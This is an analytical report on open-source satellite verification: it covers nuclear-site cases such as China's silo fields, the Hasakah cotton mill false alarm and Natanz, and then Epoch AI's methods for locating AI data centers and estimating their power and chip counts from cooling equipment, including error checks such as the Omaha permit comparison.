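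Less than a month later Matt Korda of the Federation of American Scientists found a second field near Hami, 380 kilometers to the northwest. He and Hans Kristensen described it in the federation's *China Is Building A Second Nuclear Missile Silo Field*. Builders had started work in March and had since put dome-shaped shelters over at least 14 silos and cleared ground for 19 more. From the complex's grid-like outline, Korda and Kristensen estimated that it "may eventually include approximately 110 silos."

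Only 33 of those 110 silos showed any sign of construction on the ground at the time. The Federation sensibly inferred the other 77 by extending the pattern, and presented them as an inference. But the Arms Control Association's *New Chinese Missile Silo Fields Discovered* described the result as the "discovery of an additional 110 missile silos." People often drop qualifications when they repeat a finding, and a government that reads the retelling may think the analysts claimed more than they did.

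On August 12 an institute of the US Air Force reported a third field, in Inner Mongolia.

American officials had already said that China was expanding its nuclear arsenal. Earlier in 2021 Admiral Charles Richard, the head of US Strategic Command, said he expected China's stockpile "to double (if not triple or quadruple)" over the next decade, as quoted in The War Zone's *China Increasing Its Intercontinental Ballistic Missile Silos By A Factor Of Ten*. He offered no pictures, and a skeptic could easily have thought he was arguing for his budget. After the Hami discovery, Strategic Command wrote on Twitter that the public had twice in two months discovered what the command had been saying all along. In its 2023 annual report on China's military, the Pentagon counted at least 300 silos across the three fields and judged that China had loaded missiles into some of them.

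China did not confirm the silo fields when analysts published their findings, and no inspector could visit. The silos are still about as close to accepted fact as they could be without China's confirmation, because several groups found the same pattern in satellite images that anyone could buy.

The number of missiles was much harder to determine. China had built decoy silos before, and the *Washington Post* story described an American Cold War plan to move a limited number of missiles among many silos so that Soviet planners would not know which were loaded. Lewis thought China might be planning something similar. If so, a count of silos would overstate the number of missiles several times over. Speaking of his work in general, he said in Photonics Focus' *Satellite warriors*, "We don't ever see a nuclear weapon or missile." Analysts infer the rest from the buildings, roads and fences they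 can see.

### A cotton mill in Syria

An instructive mistake began inside the IAEA after Israel bombed the Syrian reactor, when the agency investigated whether Syria had other secret nuclear sites. Its investigators also believed that A. Q. Khan, the Pakistani engineer who had sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, had another, unidentified customer. According to *U.N. probes possible Syria-Pakistan nuclear ties*, an Associated Press story published by CBS News in November 2011, they searched satellite images of the Middle East for a match.

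In 2006, a Kuwaiti newspaper claimed that Syria had a secret nuclear program in the northeastern city of Hasakah. Investigators at the International Atomic Energy Agency also had the building plans for a centrifuge plant that A. Q. Khan's network had sold to Libya. The largest industrial complex in Hasakah had one large hall and three smaller buildings in the same arrangement as the plans. The parking lots also looked alike, and both included a covered area to shade cars. Syria didn't reply when the agency asked to visit.

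The suspicion had some basis, but the only evidence of centrifuges was rumor and a resemblance between rooftops. According to Arms Control Wonk's *AP On Hasaka* (2011), the Libyan plans were detailed enough to specify where to hang the toilet paper. The investigators could not compare such details with the Syrian building because they had seen only its outside. They never checked when Syria built it, or at least not well enough to rule out a centrifuge plant.

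The correction came less than two weeks after the matter became public. On October 24, 2011, after hearing that reporters were asking about the site, Lewis posted its coordinates in Arms Control Wonk's *Hasaka Spinning Factory* (2011). He included the website of a cotton-spinning company whose ground photographs seemed to match the satellite view. He was inclined to believe the website but acknowledged that Syria might have converted the buildings. In a follow-up, Lewis (2011) reduced the question to whether the construction dates fitted the company's story and whether the buildings showed any signs of another purpose.

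A reader commented that the mill had once used East German machines and that the Germans should be able to verify this. Paul-Anton Krüger, a reporter at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung*, set out to check. He found manufacturers' logos on machines in the website's photographs and started making calls. One supplier's representative, who had worked there, called it "100 percent a spinning mill." Krüger then asked Jürgen Grobe, the head of a textile engineering firm in Chemnitz, whether he knew anything about the place, and Grobe replied, "I built that thing!"

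Grobe had been chief engineer at the mill from 1981 until the handover in April 1984. He described the layout to Krüger before seeing the satellite picture. The three smaller buildings were warehouses for raw cotton, raw polyester and finished yarn. The mill spun two parts cotton to one part polyester, so the warehouses differed in size.

Because an interested party can misremember or lie, Lewis wanted physical evidence. *Closing The File On Hasaka* (Arms Control Wonk, 2011) describes how he found an American Landsat image from May 1984 and laid it over a recent picture, using the river and roads as guides. He saw a faint blue box where the mill stands, and two colleagues agreed. Khan's first documented approach to a foreign customer was in January 1984, long after Grobe had started building.

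Outside analysts did this with phone calls and a free 27-year-old picture. Lewis remarks that the IAEA could also have called the machine makers, but an international inspector, unlike a reporter, can't ask around without causing a diplomatic incident.

Lewis also draws a lesson about claims shared only in private. Three well-informed people told him that they had already heard about the Hasakah site, so the rumor had been circulating among officials for some time. If Syria had confessed to its reactor, he suggests, officials who knew the rumor would have whispered that Syria was hiding something better at Hasakah, and nobody able to refute them would have heard. He compares this to a 2005 rumor that North Korea had put up a reviewing stand for an imminent nuclear test. That rumor never went into any official briefing, so no one scrutinized it, and by the time it reached the *New York Times*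 it included a "luxurious" stand, though no stand existed.

Private signals can be worse than public ones, even though spy agencies have sharper cameras and human sources. The evidence about Hasakah was wrong, and the error lasted for years because the evidence was secret. Publication exposed the evidence to the project's retired chief engineer, a commenter who signed himself "b" and others who knew about spinning machines.

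### A hotel and other false alarms

Pabian's other example is an Iranian hotel that could have been mistaken for a reactor, though he names no analyst who made that mistake. Iran had told the IAEA that it would build a research reactor at Shiraz. Google Earth's historical images showed a large round pit with a circular concrete foundation near that city, and the reactor at Arak had looked rather similar at the same stage. An analyst who knew both facts could easily have taken the pit for the planned reactor. Photographs that passers-by had posted online, along with construction websites, showed that the foundation belonged to a round 30-story hotel next to a vast shopping mall. An earlier image showed an amusement park on the site in 2005.

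Some of the suspicious sites that outsiders publicized turned out to be ordinary. In 1998 a magazine printed a picture of a livestock pen and said it was India's nuclear test site. In 2009 several websites speculated that a building in Myanmar was a reactor, although the IAEA had already established that it was a machine shop (Hibbs 2011, *Uranium Enrichment Program in Syria?*). In 2013 a former CIA analyst found a "mystery complex" near Kashgar in western China, which Stefan Geens, a blogger who knew the area, identified as an industrial park.

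In 2015 the opposition group that had named Natanz wrongly announced that there was an underground enrichment plant in Tehran. A blogger found that the group's photograph of the interior came from a company's brochure and showed a room above ground. Lewis and Krüger found someone who had recently visited the site, and Lewis confirmed in Arms Control Wonk's *Background on False Lavizan-3 Story* (2015) that it made identification documents, as Iran said. A source's past success is evidently a weaker guide to its next claim than one might hope, especially if Lewis is right about where the Natanz tip came from.

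Sometimes the accused government corrects an analysis itself. In 2021 Fox News showed satellite images of suspicious vehicles at Sanjarian, an Iranian site with a history of nuclear weapons work. The media chief at Iran's UN mission replied that the vehicles belonged to a television crew filming a series. Albright and Burkhard (2021), in *Just What is Going on at Sanjarian?*, conceded that the analysis was a misinterpretation and that a consultant to their own institute had supported it. They also accused Iran of exploiting the error to distract from the site's past. Iran surely was doing so, as any government would with a rival's published mistake.

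These cases can't give a false alarm rate, because nobody knows how many suspicious buildings analysts looked at and quietly dismissed, or how many real sites they missed. The cases do suggest where false alarms come from. In nearly every false alarm, somebody expected to find a nuclear site before looking at the picture, and the building's outline fit that expectation. A construction date or someone who had been inside usually settled the question, and a sharper image seldom did.

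### What inspectors can do with a bought picture

The IAEA also buys commercial imagery. It set up its own analysis unit in 2001 so that it could work independently of the governments that send it intelligence. Pabian describes the agency using imagery to plan inspections, check what governments have declared, and look for undeclared activity. When the United States passed on the coordinates of Natanz and Arak, staff in Vienna examined commercial photographs of both. The photographs let them check the American tip for themselves, and they could show such pictures to Iran without exposing any government's spy satellites.

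Unlike a private institute, the International Atomic Energy Agency can follow up on a satellite image with an inspection. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and conclude a safeguards agreement that opens their nuclear material to inspection. Inspectors may measure the material, compare it with the state's records and ask for a facility's design.

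When ElBaradei visited Natanz, he found the plant more advanced than the IAEA had realized, the Arms Control Association reported. Iran told him that the small pilot plant would start in June 2003 and that centrifuges would go into the main plant from early 2005, dates that satellite images could not have shown. *The Iranian Gas Centrifuge Uranium Enrichment Plant at Natanz* (Albright and Hinderstein, 2003), published three weeks after his visit, repeated the IAEA's description of the centrifuges as sophisticated and the product of a large, expensive effort. The outside analysts now depended on the inspectors for the most important facts about the site they had publicized.

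Inspectors can also wipe surfaces and test the dust for traces of uranium, which is called environmental sampling. Where they may do so depends on what the state has signed. IAEA (2003), the agency's June report on Iran, describes a dispute over a workshop connected with the centrifuges. Iran said it was obliged to allow visits and sampling there only if it had accepted an Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement, which it hadn't. It still let inspectors see part of the workshop in March and all of it in May, and said it would consider sampling.

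The IAEA's inspection powers are limited. Syria allowed only one visit to the bombed reactor. In 2011 the IAEA concluded that the building had "very likely" been a reactor, and its board found Syria in breach and referred the case to the UN Security Council, where China and Russia opposed any further action. Hibbs thought an inspection at Hasakah would have found little anyway, because a guilty government would have had years to remove the evidence.

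### Where data centers differ

Some nuclear plants are easy to identify because few buildings resemble them and few countries have them. Albright and Hinderstein estimated that about ten countries could build what Iran had built at Natanz. Finding such a plant in an unexpected country is a discovery in itself. There are thousands of lawful data centers, so an analyst who proves that a building in Inner Mongolia is full of computers would still have to show why that matters.

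The contrast is weaker for centrifuge plants, because they can look like cotton mills and Hibbs calls their technology "comparatively easy to hide." Data centers have their cooling equipment outside. They also have suppliers, contractors and local officials, the kind of people who established what the Hasakah site was.

When Albright and Hinderstein published, the treaty already defined what Iran was forbidden to do, and that definition was narrower than the headlines suggested. Iran's safeguards agreement didn't require it to admit inspectors to a new plant until six months before nuclear material arrived. The Carnegie Endowment (2003) noted that if Iran had run no such material through the centrifuges, failing to disclose Natanz at once was not a violation. Although Natanz itself was arguably legal at that point, the IAEA did find in June 2003 that Iran had failed to meet its obligations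 to report nuclear material and the places where it had stored and processed it (Arms Control Association, *Iran Failed to Comply With Nuclear NPT, IAEA Reports*).

The Chinese silos are the closest precedent, because no treaty limits data centers and Beijing had never accepted a limit on silos. Korda and Eveleth could therefore prove that the silos existed but not that China had broken any rule. Their finding still shaped American opinion about Chinese intentions, but it gave nobody grounds for a formal complaint and left China with no specific charge to answer.

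No one has the authority to follow up with an inspection, either. In 2003 ElBaradei could walk through Natanz and ask when the machines would start, and delaying his visit hurt Iran politically. Neither Epoch AI nor Washington can require Huawei to open a building in Horinger so they can count the chips.

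## Finding an AI data center and telling it from other buildings

Epoch AI usually begins its search for a data center with a written source, such as a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or another organization's database.

### From a news story to a building

OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene was already on an older Epoch AI list of GPU clusters (groups of AI chips that work together as one machine). The data company Aterio reported another site, Goodnight. The *New York Times* alerted Epoch AI to Amazon data centers in Mississippi.

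Epoch AI's analysts had read that some of the Amazon sites were in Madison County, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers just north of the state capital. They looked over the county in Google Earth and noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they found buildings that could have been data centers. They then used sharp aerial photographs to compare these with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana, and the buildings matched.

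When Google Earth's images are too old to show recent land clearing, Epoch AI searches Sentinel-2 images. Once its analysts find a site, they get a high-resolution image of it, mostly through the reseller SkyWatch.

A skeptic could repeat nearly all of the Madison County search in an afternoon, unlike the Natanz identification, which relied partly on confidential sources. The search is weakest at its last step, where Epoch AI's analysts recognized the buildings by their resemblance to others. The IAEA's investigators used similar reasoning when they matched a Syrian cotton mill to the plans of a centrifuge plant. Epoch AI could check its identification against an earlier newspaper report that placed Amazon in the state and against American county records, which name a site's owner. An analyst looking at an unfamiliar building in a country with few public records has neither check.

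Analysts looking for one data center sometimes find others nearby. While searching for part of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's analysts came across sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. This only works where data centers cluster, and it finds the neighbors of sites that somebody has already reported.

If Epoch AI finds nothing in the pictures, it uses AI tools to search for documents, which often contain a more precise address. An address may still not identify the right building. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers*, a 2026 study, matched lists of addresses to building outlines on OpenStreetMap, a free map that volunteers maintain, and checked the matches against satellite and aerial pictures. Some addresses were out of date or belonged to a different building on the same campus, and some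 data centers were too new to appear on the map.

Very early images rarely show what a site is for. In October 2024 Khazna, a Gulf company, announced a large data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. The Federation of American Scientists examined an image of the site from five months earlier and found two fenced construction yards and some white storage units, which could have belonged to many kinds of project.

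### What to look for

The main building of a data center is not very distinctive. The Federation describes it as the largest building in the area, with a flat or gently sloping roof that is often white or pale to reflect heat. Epoch AI therefore looks around it for cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation. A warehouse or factory might have one of them, but Epoch AI says the combination distinguishes a modern AI data center. The Federation recommends images with a resolution of 50 centimeters or sharper for identifying them.

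Cooling equipment appears as rows of rectangular units, and the fans on top sometimes look like dark holes. Cooling towers, which get rid of heat by evaporating water, have a few large fans. Air-cooled chillers are long boxes, each with a grid of small fans. At Abilene, Epoch AI counted 24 fans on each unit and concluded that the units were air-cooled chillers. Unusually, the first Colossus site in Memphis has both types.

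The large fans on a cooling tower are easy to see in a high-resolution image. A chiller's fans are roughly a meter across, so each is only about three pixels wide in a 30-centimeter image. Epoch AI finds images of 30 centimeters or sharper helpful for counting them, while the Federation thinks they are generally distinct only in images sharper than that. Water-cooled chillers usually stand indoors, so they don't appear in the images.

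Backup generators look like thin, pale rectangles in a regular row beside the main building. Unlike chillers, they have no fans on top, though a sharp image may show exhaust stacks. A generator the size of a 12-meter shipping container is about 24 pixels long and 5 wide in an image with 50-centimeter pixels. In a Sentinel-2 image, it would fill less than a third of one pixel. Gas turbines, which some sites use as their main power source, are larger and have round exhaust stacks.

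In the United States, a substation is an open gray slab with steel frames, thick cables and boxy transformers. The transformers distinguish it from a switchyard, which routes power without changing the voltage. High-voltage lines often lead to the substation, though the cables from it to the data center may run underground.

These descriptions come mostly from American sites, and the Federation calls them guidelines, not strict rules. Substations vary most. In China they are often inside a rectangular building, and an analyst has to look for the cables coming out of it. Operators in the Emirates may put them indoors to protect the equipment from the heat, and others do so to reduce noise or because they use a compact, gas-insulated type. The substation, one of the three features, then looks like a shed, and if the cables are also buried, the image may show no sign of it.

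Amazon's AI data centers are hard to identify even in the United States. Amazon is one of the world's largest owners of AI chips, but its standard data center lacks the most useful clue, obvious fans outside. The building can still hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as newer chips pack more power into the same space.

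### What else looks like a data center

Warehouses are the most obvious buildings to mistake for data centers, since they're also huge, flat-roofed and often pale. The Federation's test is to look at the building's edges. If only trucks and loading bays are visible there, it is probably a warehouse.

Factories are harder to tell apart from data centers because many also need cooling and their own substation. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, warn that satellites may struggle to tell data centers from other industrial buildings, and suggest that cooling may be the key difference. But on a small building, cooling equipment alone is weak evidence. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, point out that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets use the same air-cooled chillers as small data centers.

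Cryptocurrency mines are also buildings full of computers that run day and night. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 of them in the United States, with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW. The largest draw up to 500 MW, about three times the IT power of Huawei's site in Horinger. Koopmanschap and Barten note that the mines' steady demand resembles a data center's, which is a problem for anyone who searches electricity records. Images are more useful for telling the two apart, because miners can stop when the power fails and so generally don't need the long rows of diesel generators that data centers have.

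A substation next to a data center may serve another customer, and in a place like the New Albany business park, an analyst has to decide which cooling units and generators belong to which company. Analysts also have to decide where one site ends. Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more nearby buildings that run specialized AI hardware and share a hardware owner or a facility operator. Its rule of thumb for "nearby" is less than 10 kilometers. Two governments that drew the boundary differently could look at the same buildings and disagree about whether any one site exceeded a limit.

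The building hardest to tell from an AI data center is an ordinary data center, which runs websites, stores files or processes payments. Both have the same kinds of generators and substations, and their cooling differs mainly in quantity. Scher and Thiergart think satellite images are unlikely to separate AI from non-AI data centers. Epoch AI distinguishes them largely by using ownership and chip-sales records. An agreement that limited only AI data centers would depend on those records as much as on satellite images.

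### How much Epoch AI has found

In November 2025, the 13 American sites tracked by Epoch AI held about 2.5 million H100 equivalents, out of roughly 15 million delivered to customers worldwide. Epoch AI gave the share as about 15 percent, though the rounded figures come to nearly 17. Epoch AI's page *AI data centers* put coverage at 44 percent across 86 sites in September 2026. On December 3 the estimate was 46 percent, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent.

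The calculation is a simple division:

coverage = computing capacity at the listed sites ÷ computing capacity of all AI chips in use worldwide

Both numbers are estimates. Epoch AI rarely knows which chips a site contains, so it usually estimates the top number from cooling equipment and each owner's recent purchases, assuming that chips go into service about three months after they are sold. The bottom number comes from Epoch AI's chip sales database, which relies partly on analysts' estimates. If the true total at the listed sites is somewhat higher than estimated and the true world total somewhat lower, the errors multiply. As one would expect from this, the central estimate is about 1.5 times the lower end of the interval, and the upper end is about 1.7 times the central estimate.

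So the share that Epoch AI hasn't located could be anywhere from about a fifth to 70 percent. The share that open sources can't find is smaller, because some of the missing capacity is in buildings that the analysts know about or could find easily. Epoch AI mostly leaves out data centers that opened before 2024, adds planned sites only after construction has begun and completion looks likely, and works through the largest sites first. The rest of the missing capacity includes obscure sites that no news story or database mentions, and many data centers below 100 MW that together could add up to a lot of computing.

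Coverage has also become harder to raise. Expanding the list from 13 sites to 86 raised coverage by 29 percentage points in ten months, but adding roughly ten more sites that autumn raised it by only two points. The world's stock of chips keeps growing, and each new site tends to be smaller than the ones Epoch AI listed first.

An analyst can know that a company has many AI chips without knowing where they are, because owners are easier to trace than buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, count 20.2 million AI chips worldwide and find a named owner for 15.7 million, about 78 percent.

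The listed sites are also spread very unevenly. Only three of the 86 sites in the September version were in China, according to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, a web page that maps Epoch AI's data. Globaïa attributes the low count to what open sources can verify and warns against reading it as a sign of where companies are building. Texas alone had 14 sites in a slightly later version. Epoch AI accepts smaller sites abroad than in the United States to balance the list, but the gap remains large.

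This difference matters more for an agreement between rivals than the overall percentage does. In game theory, a public signal works only if it is more likely to look suspicious when a state cheats. If a secret American site would probably appear in the database and a secret Chinese one probably wouldn't, the threat of exposure would restrain only the United States. Beijing could reasonably call such a report unfair, and Washington could reasonably doubt that it was enough. Both governments can treat a site's presence in the database as useful evidence, but they can infer very little from its absence.

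### Searching a whole country

Most of Epoch AI's successes in finding data centers began with a rough location. The Federation of American Scientists thinks satellite imagery is "not well suited for identifying data centers from scratch," partly because recent, sharp images are hard to get and partly because the buildings may look too generic to recognize.

Cost is a large part of the problem. At $15 per square kilometer, the bottom of the Federation's price range, one set of pictures would cost about $28,500 for Madison County, $18 million for Inner Mongolia and $144 million for all of China. The Federation says that most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to opening, so an analyst trying to catch them under construction would have to buy new pictures about once a year.

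Free satellite images can narrow the search by showing cleared land, but land is also cleared for housing estates, warehouses and solar farms. An analyst could start near big power lines and fiber-optic cables, where many new American sites cluster. That still leaves too much ground to inspect by eye, so several researchers have looked at automating the work.

In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a classifier, a program that sorts satellite pictures by whether they show a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site above 10 MW in Clymer's sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW, and one of the smallest was a university cluster.

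Cooling equipment is a plausible physical reason for a limit around there. A 10 MW site holds roughly 10,000 H100 chips and fits in a building of about 2,000 square meters, but it needs large cooling towers or water-cooled chillers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an American survey of commercial buildings that found cooling towers at 43 percent of those above 18,500 square meters and 3 percent of smaller ones. A building of 2,000 square meters with an array of towers therefore stands out. Below about 5 to 10 MW, towers stop being economical, and the site uses the same cooling equipment as a hotel.

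Still, the evidence for a 10 MW threshold is weak. The largest site the classifier missed was 3.2 MW, and the sample had none between that and 10 MW, so the classifier's real limit could be well below 10 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on a single analysis, and say it shows that detection is possible at that scale, not what the smallest detectable site is. They don't report how many large sites were in the sample, and a perfect score means less if there were few. Even finding 30 out of 30 would be compatible with a true miss rate of nearly 10 percent. Clymer's program also judged sites of known capacity, and an owner trying to hide a data center would make the task harder.

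Koopmanschap and Barten also give no figure for how often the classifier mistook an ordinary building for a data center, which may be the most important number for a national search. OpenStreetMap has more than 64 million building outlines in the United States, according to the study that matched addresses to buildings. If size alone ruled out 99 percent of them and a program wrongly flagged 1 percent of the remaining 640,000, it would produce 6,400 false alarms. Konstantin Pilz and Lennart Heim estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW, though they thought this was probably an undercount. Even if all 1,325 were in the United States and the program found every one, only about one flag in six would be correct.

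Those error rates are invented, but they show why a program that does well on a test set might still be a poor source of public accusations. It could work as a filter, since one person spending five minutes on each of the 7,725 flags would finish in about 16 weeks. Buying a sharp, recent picture of each site at $500 would cost about $3.9 million. A government could afford that more easily than a nonprofit, but it would have no obligation to publish what it found.

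The Federation describes automated detection as still "primarily conceptual," since it would need many training images and a reliable way to separate data centers from other industrial buildings. Clymer's classifier is a partial exception. Other recent work covers only one of the three features, the substation. *GEO-Bench-2* (2025), a set of tests for AI models that analyze pictures of the earth, uses a sample from a collection of Sentinel-2 images that shows substations in more than 27,000 places. *Comparing Object Detection Models for Electrical Substation Component Mapping* (2025) uses 1,389 sharper pictures of American substations, with a box drawn around each component. Such models could help find places with a large power supply, but towns and factories have substations too. A model trained on open-air American substations would presumably do badly on the covered ones in China.

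Once analysts know where a site is, even a low-resolution sensor can be informative. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) uses TEMPO, a NASA instrument that scans the contiguous United States every hour, to measure pollution from the gas plant that powers Colossus 2. Each TEMPO pixel covers 9 square kilometers, and the plant is about 1.5 kilometers from the data center, across the state line in Mississippi. The researchers could connect the two because they already knew that the plant supplied the data center. At an unidentified site, the same reading would suggest only that something was burning fuel. TEMPO also doesn't cover China.

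## Estimating power and computing capacity from images

Nearly all the electricity that computers use ends up as heat, so a building whose cooling equipment can remove 100 MW can't run much more than 100 MW of computers for long. Epoch AI therefore estimates a data center's power capacity mainly by counting its cooling units.

### From fans to megawatts

Epoch AI gets from an image to a number of chips with five short formulas:

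cooling capacity = number of cooling units × capacity of each unit

IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

number of chips = IT power ÷ power per chip, including the chip's share of the other computing equipment

H100e = number of chips × operations per second per chip ÷ (1.979 × 10¹⁵)

Counting the cooling units is slow but takes little judgment. Estimating their capacity is harder because the manufacturers' labels are illegible in satellite images. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and used regression to derive formulas that predict capacity. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans. Cooling towers have a separate formula because they have only a few fans, and the fans' diameter matters more.

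Fans are a good guide to capacity because both kinds of unit shed heat by moving air, and more or bigger fans generally move more of it. Small measuring errors have a limited effect on the estimate. If capacity grows in proportion to the fan's area, a one-pixel error in the width of a fan 18 pixels wide changes the estimate by about 11 percent.

The cooling overhead allows for heat that doesn't come from the computers. Power supplies and lighting also warm the building, so the cooling capacity should lie between the IT power and the total facility power. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Anatomy Part 2* gives a rule of thumb that cooling takes 60 to 80 percent of the electricity that doesn't go to the computers, while electrical losses, lighting and small uses take the rest. In a site with 100 MW of IT power and a peak PUE of 1.4, everything except the computers uses 40 MW, of which 8 to 16 MW goes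 to these non-cooling uses and turns into heat. That makes the overhead about 1.08 to 1.16, or slightly more if pumps and fans inside the building add heat.

Epoch AI assumes by default a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for everyone else. These values draw partly on the Uptime Institute, an industry body, which reports an average PUE of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. Google averaged 1.09 in 2025. Because of the defaults, identical rows of chillers can lead to different estimates for different owners. With 100 MW of IT power, the estimate of total facility power would be 120 MW for an Amazon site and 140 MW for a lesser-known company's site.

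### A check in Omaha

Epoch AI illustrates the method with a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska. A sharp image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters in diameter. Epoch uses the model to estimate their total cooling capacity at 210.5 MW, which Epoch says almost exactly matches the figure in a permit document.

The permit lists a flow of water, 144,480 gallons per minute, so Epoch AI had to convert it into heat. Engineers rate cooling towers in tons. One cooling tower ton is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts, and by convention it needs a flow of 3 gallons per minute:

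144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The two figures are less than 1 percent apart, but they don't describe seven towers. Westwood Solutions, which represents Google in Omaha according to 3 News Now's *Google seeks to stretch farther in northwest Omaha*, holds the permit for the towers. The Nebraska Department of Environment and Energy's *Fact Sheet for OP25S2-008* (2025) lists 14 towers in two buildings, with two cells (one for each fan) per tower and a flow of 5,160 gallons per minute per cell. The 144,480 gallons per minute are the total for all 28 cells. One building with seven towers has a flow of 72,240 gallons per minute, which converts to about 106 MW.

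Read literally, the caption implies that the model overestimated by a factor of two. Almost certainly, the caption is wrong and the 210.5 MW covers both buildings. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists an IT power of 79 MW for each building, and a building with 79 MW of computers would not need 210 MW of cooling. The mistake does not undermine the model's success at Omaha, but the caption and the permit are both public, so a skeptical official in Beijing could compare them and find an error of 100 percent in the showcase example.

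The next step gives a higher cooling overhead than expected for Google. Half of 210.5 MW is about 105 MW, and dividing that by 79 MW gives 1.33, but the overhead should be below Google's default peak PUE of 1.2. One explanation would be that each building has a spare tower, which operators often install in case another breaks down. The six working towers would then provide about 90 MW, for a reasonable overhead of 1.14. Whatever the reason here, an analyst has to decide how many of the units in an image the building needs, and a spare tower looks like any other.

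The permit is also only an indirect measure of heat, because the convention of 3 gallons per minute per ton assumes that water cools by 10 degrees Fahrenheit as it passes through the tower. If it cooled by 15 degrees, the same flow would carry away 50 percent more heat. Omaha therefore shows that the model can predict a tower's nominal rating from its fans. How much heat the towers could remove in practice depends on operating conditions such as the weather, the water temperature and the fan speed.

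An image can't show any of these except perhaps the weather. The Federation of American Scientists notes that an analyst can count cooling towers but can't tell how fast their fans turn, so Epoch AI has to choose typical values. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that the true capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's prediction, depending on the operating point. Epoch AI says it hasn't seen errors that large in practice.

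### How well the model has done

Epoch AI has found the actual cooling capacity in two cases, presumably including Omaha, and describes its estimates for both as near-perfect. Elsewhere it had to compare the model with another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power from a known number of chips. The model's predictions were between 77 and 118 percent of the reference values.

This range probably makes the model look more accurate than it is, because Epoch AI tuned the model using the same reference data, along with theoretical considerations. The largest error was bigger before this tuning. A stronger test would use sites not used in the tuning, preferably Chinese ones, and measure the errors before anyone changed the formulas. Some of the reference values are also estimates.

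Based on additional analysis, Epoch AI gives a more cautious figure. It expects an IT power estimate to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value 80 percent of the time. For an estimate of 100 MW, the true value would usually be between 71 and 140 MW. If this figure is right, about one estimate in five is further off, or roughly 19 of the 96 sites in the database, and no one can tell which ones.

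Estimates are better for sites with several kinds of evidence. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Epoch AI has six sources on total facility power, some of them direct reports of capacity and others based on the cooling and chip models. They range from 139 to 190 MW per building, and Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value. The highest estimate is 37 percent above the lowest, which is a narrow range for this kind of work. Across the site's eight buildings of the same design, however, the range is about 1.1 to 1.5 GW, and the 400 MW difference is more than the total power capacity of most data centers.

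The Federation reports a much wider spread for xAI's first Colossus site in Memphis, where Epoch AI's estimates run from about 200 to 500 MW. It describes these estimates as in line with the published expected capacity of 300 MW, but this is a weak test because almost any plausible figure would have fallen within the range. Some of the spread may also reflect the site's growth. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives an IT power of 139 MW for September 2024 and 340 MW for 2026. With a peak PUE of 1.4, total facility power would be 195 and 476 MW, close to the two ends of the Federation's range.

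The Federation also estimated the Colossus site's power capacity from its substations. The Memphis utility had labeled one as a planned 150 MW, and a third, unlabeled substation in the image was about the same size, so the Federation inferred that it could also supply about 150 MW. This matched the utility's announcement that xAI would receive another 150 MW, but the announcement came before the Federation's report, so it confirmed the estimate only in hindsight. The substation labeled 150 MW was delivering 142 MW, which is why the Federation cautions against treating such figures as exact.

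### Getting the equipment wrong

The largest published error came from misidentifying equipment. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook the fans in the image for evaporative cooling towers. The model returned 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the units were air-cooled condensers, which blow air over coils of hot refrigerant and evaporate no water.

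An analyst who confuses cooling towers with chillers can be off by far more than any uncertainty about fan speed, because cooling towers evaporate water, which takes up a lot of heat. Based on the Nebraska permit, one fan on a Google cooling tower in Omaha serves about 7.5 MW of cooling. SemiAnalysis's figures for Colossus 2 imply only 1.7 MW for each chiller with all its fans.

Epoch AI caught the error because 1.5 GW was absurdly high for a building of that size. If the building had been three times as large, the estimate might have looked plausible and gone into the database. The statistical margin of 1.4 would not have helped anyone notice the error, because it describes the model's usual errors when applied to the right kind of machine. Two governments that relied on such estimates would need Epoch AI's labeled images as well as its numbers, so that their own engineers could dispute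 a label.

A rough estimate can disprove a capacity claim if the claim is far enough off. In January 2026, Elon Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached 1 GW. Epoch AI's researchers estimated from a satellite image of the cooling equipment that the site had only about 350 MW of cooling capacity, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. Even if the model were off by the full factor of two, the site could have cooled only 700 MW. By August, after more construction, Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* put the site's IT power at 946 MW.

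### The same power, different chips

When the number and type of chips are known, an analyst can work in the opposite direction:

IT power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead

Server power per chip includes the chip's share of the power used by the processors, memory and networking in its server. The IT overhead covers the remaining computing equipment. Epoch AI sets it at 1.14 for every chip, based on expert advice and a reference design for an Nvidia server. Epoch AI trusts this calculation more than the cooling model but can rarely use it, because owners seldom disclose what they have installed.

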